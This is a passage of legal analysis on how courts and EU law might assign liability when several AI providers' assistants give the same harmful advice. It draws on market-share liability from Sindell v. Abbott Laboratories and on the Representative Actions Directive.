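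Courts have accepted something similar when the uncertainty was about which company caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed illnesses because their mothers took a drug called DES during pregnancy, but many couldn't find out who had made the pills. The Supreme Court of California allowed them to claim damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. A court could divide responsibility among five AI providers in the same way if their assistants had all given the same harmful advice.

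Claimants who proved the total harm would usually also have to show that the provider did something wrong. This is difficult if every answer was acceptable and the advice prevented more injuries than it caused. A loss of variety in opinions may leave no one able to sue, since nobody can say how much of the loss was theirs.

The Representative Actions Directive of 2020 also lets approved consumer organizations ask a court to stop a practice that harms consumers collectively. They do not need to prove that any individual lost money or that the company was negligent. The directive covers breaches of both the AI Act and the DSA. An organization relying on Article 55 of the AI Act would still have to prove a breach, which means showing that the risk was specific to the most advanced models.
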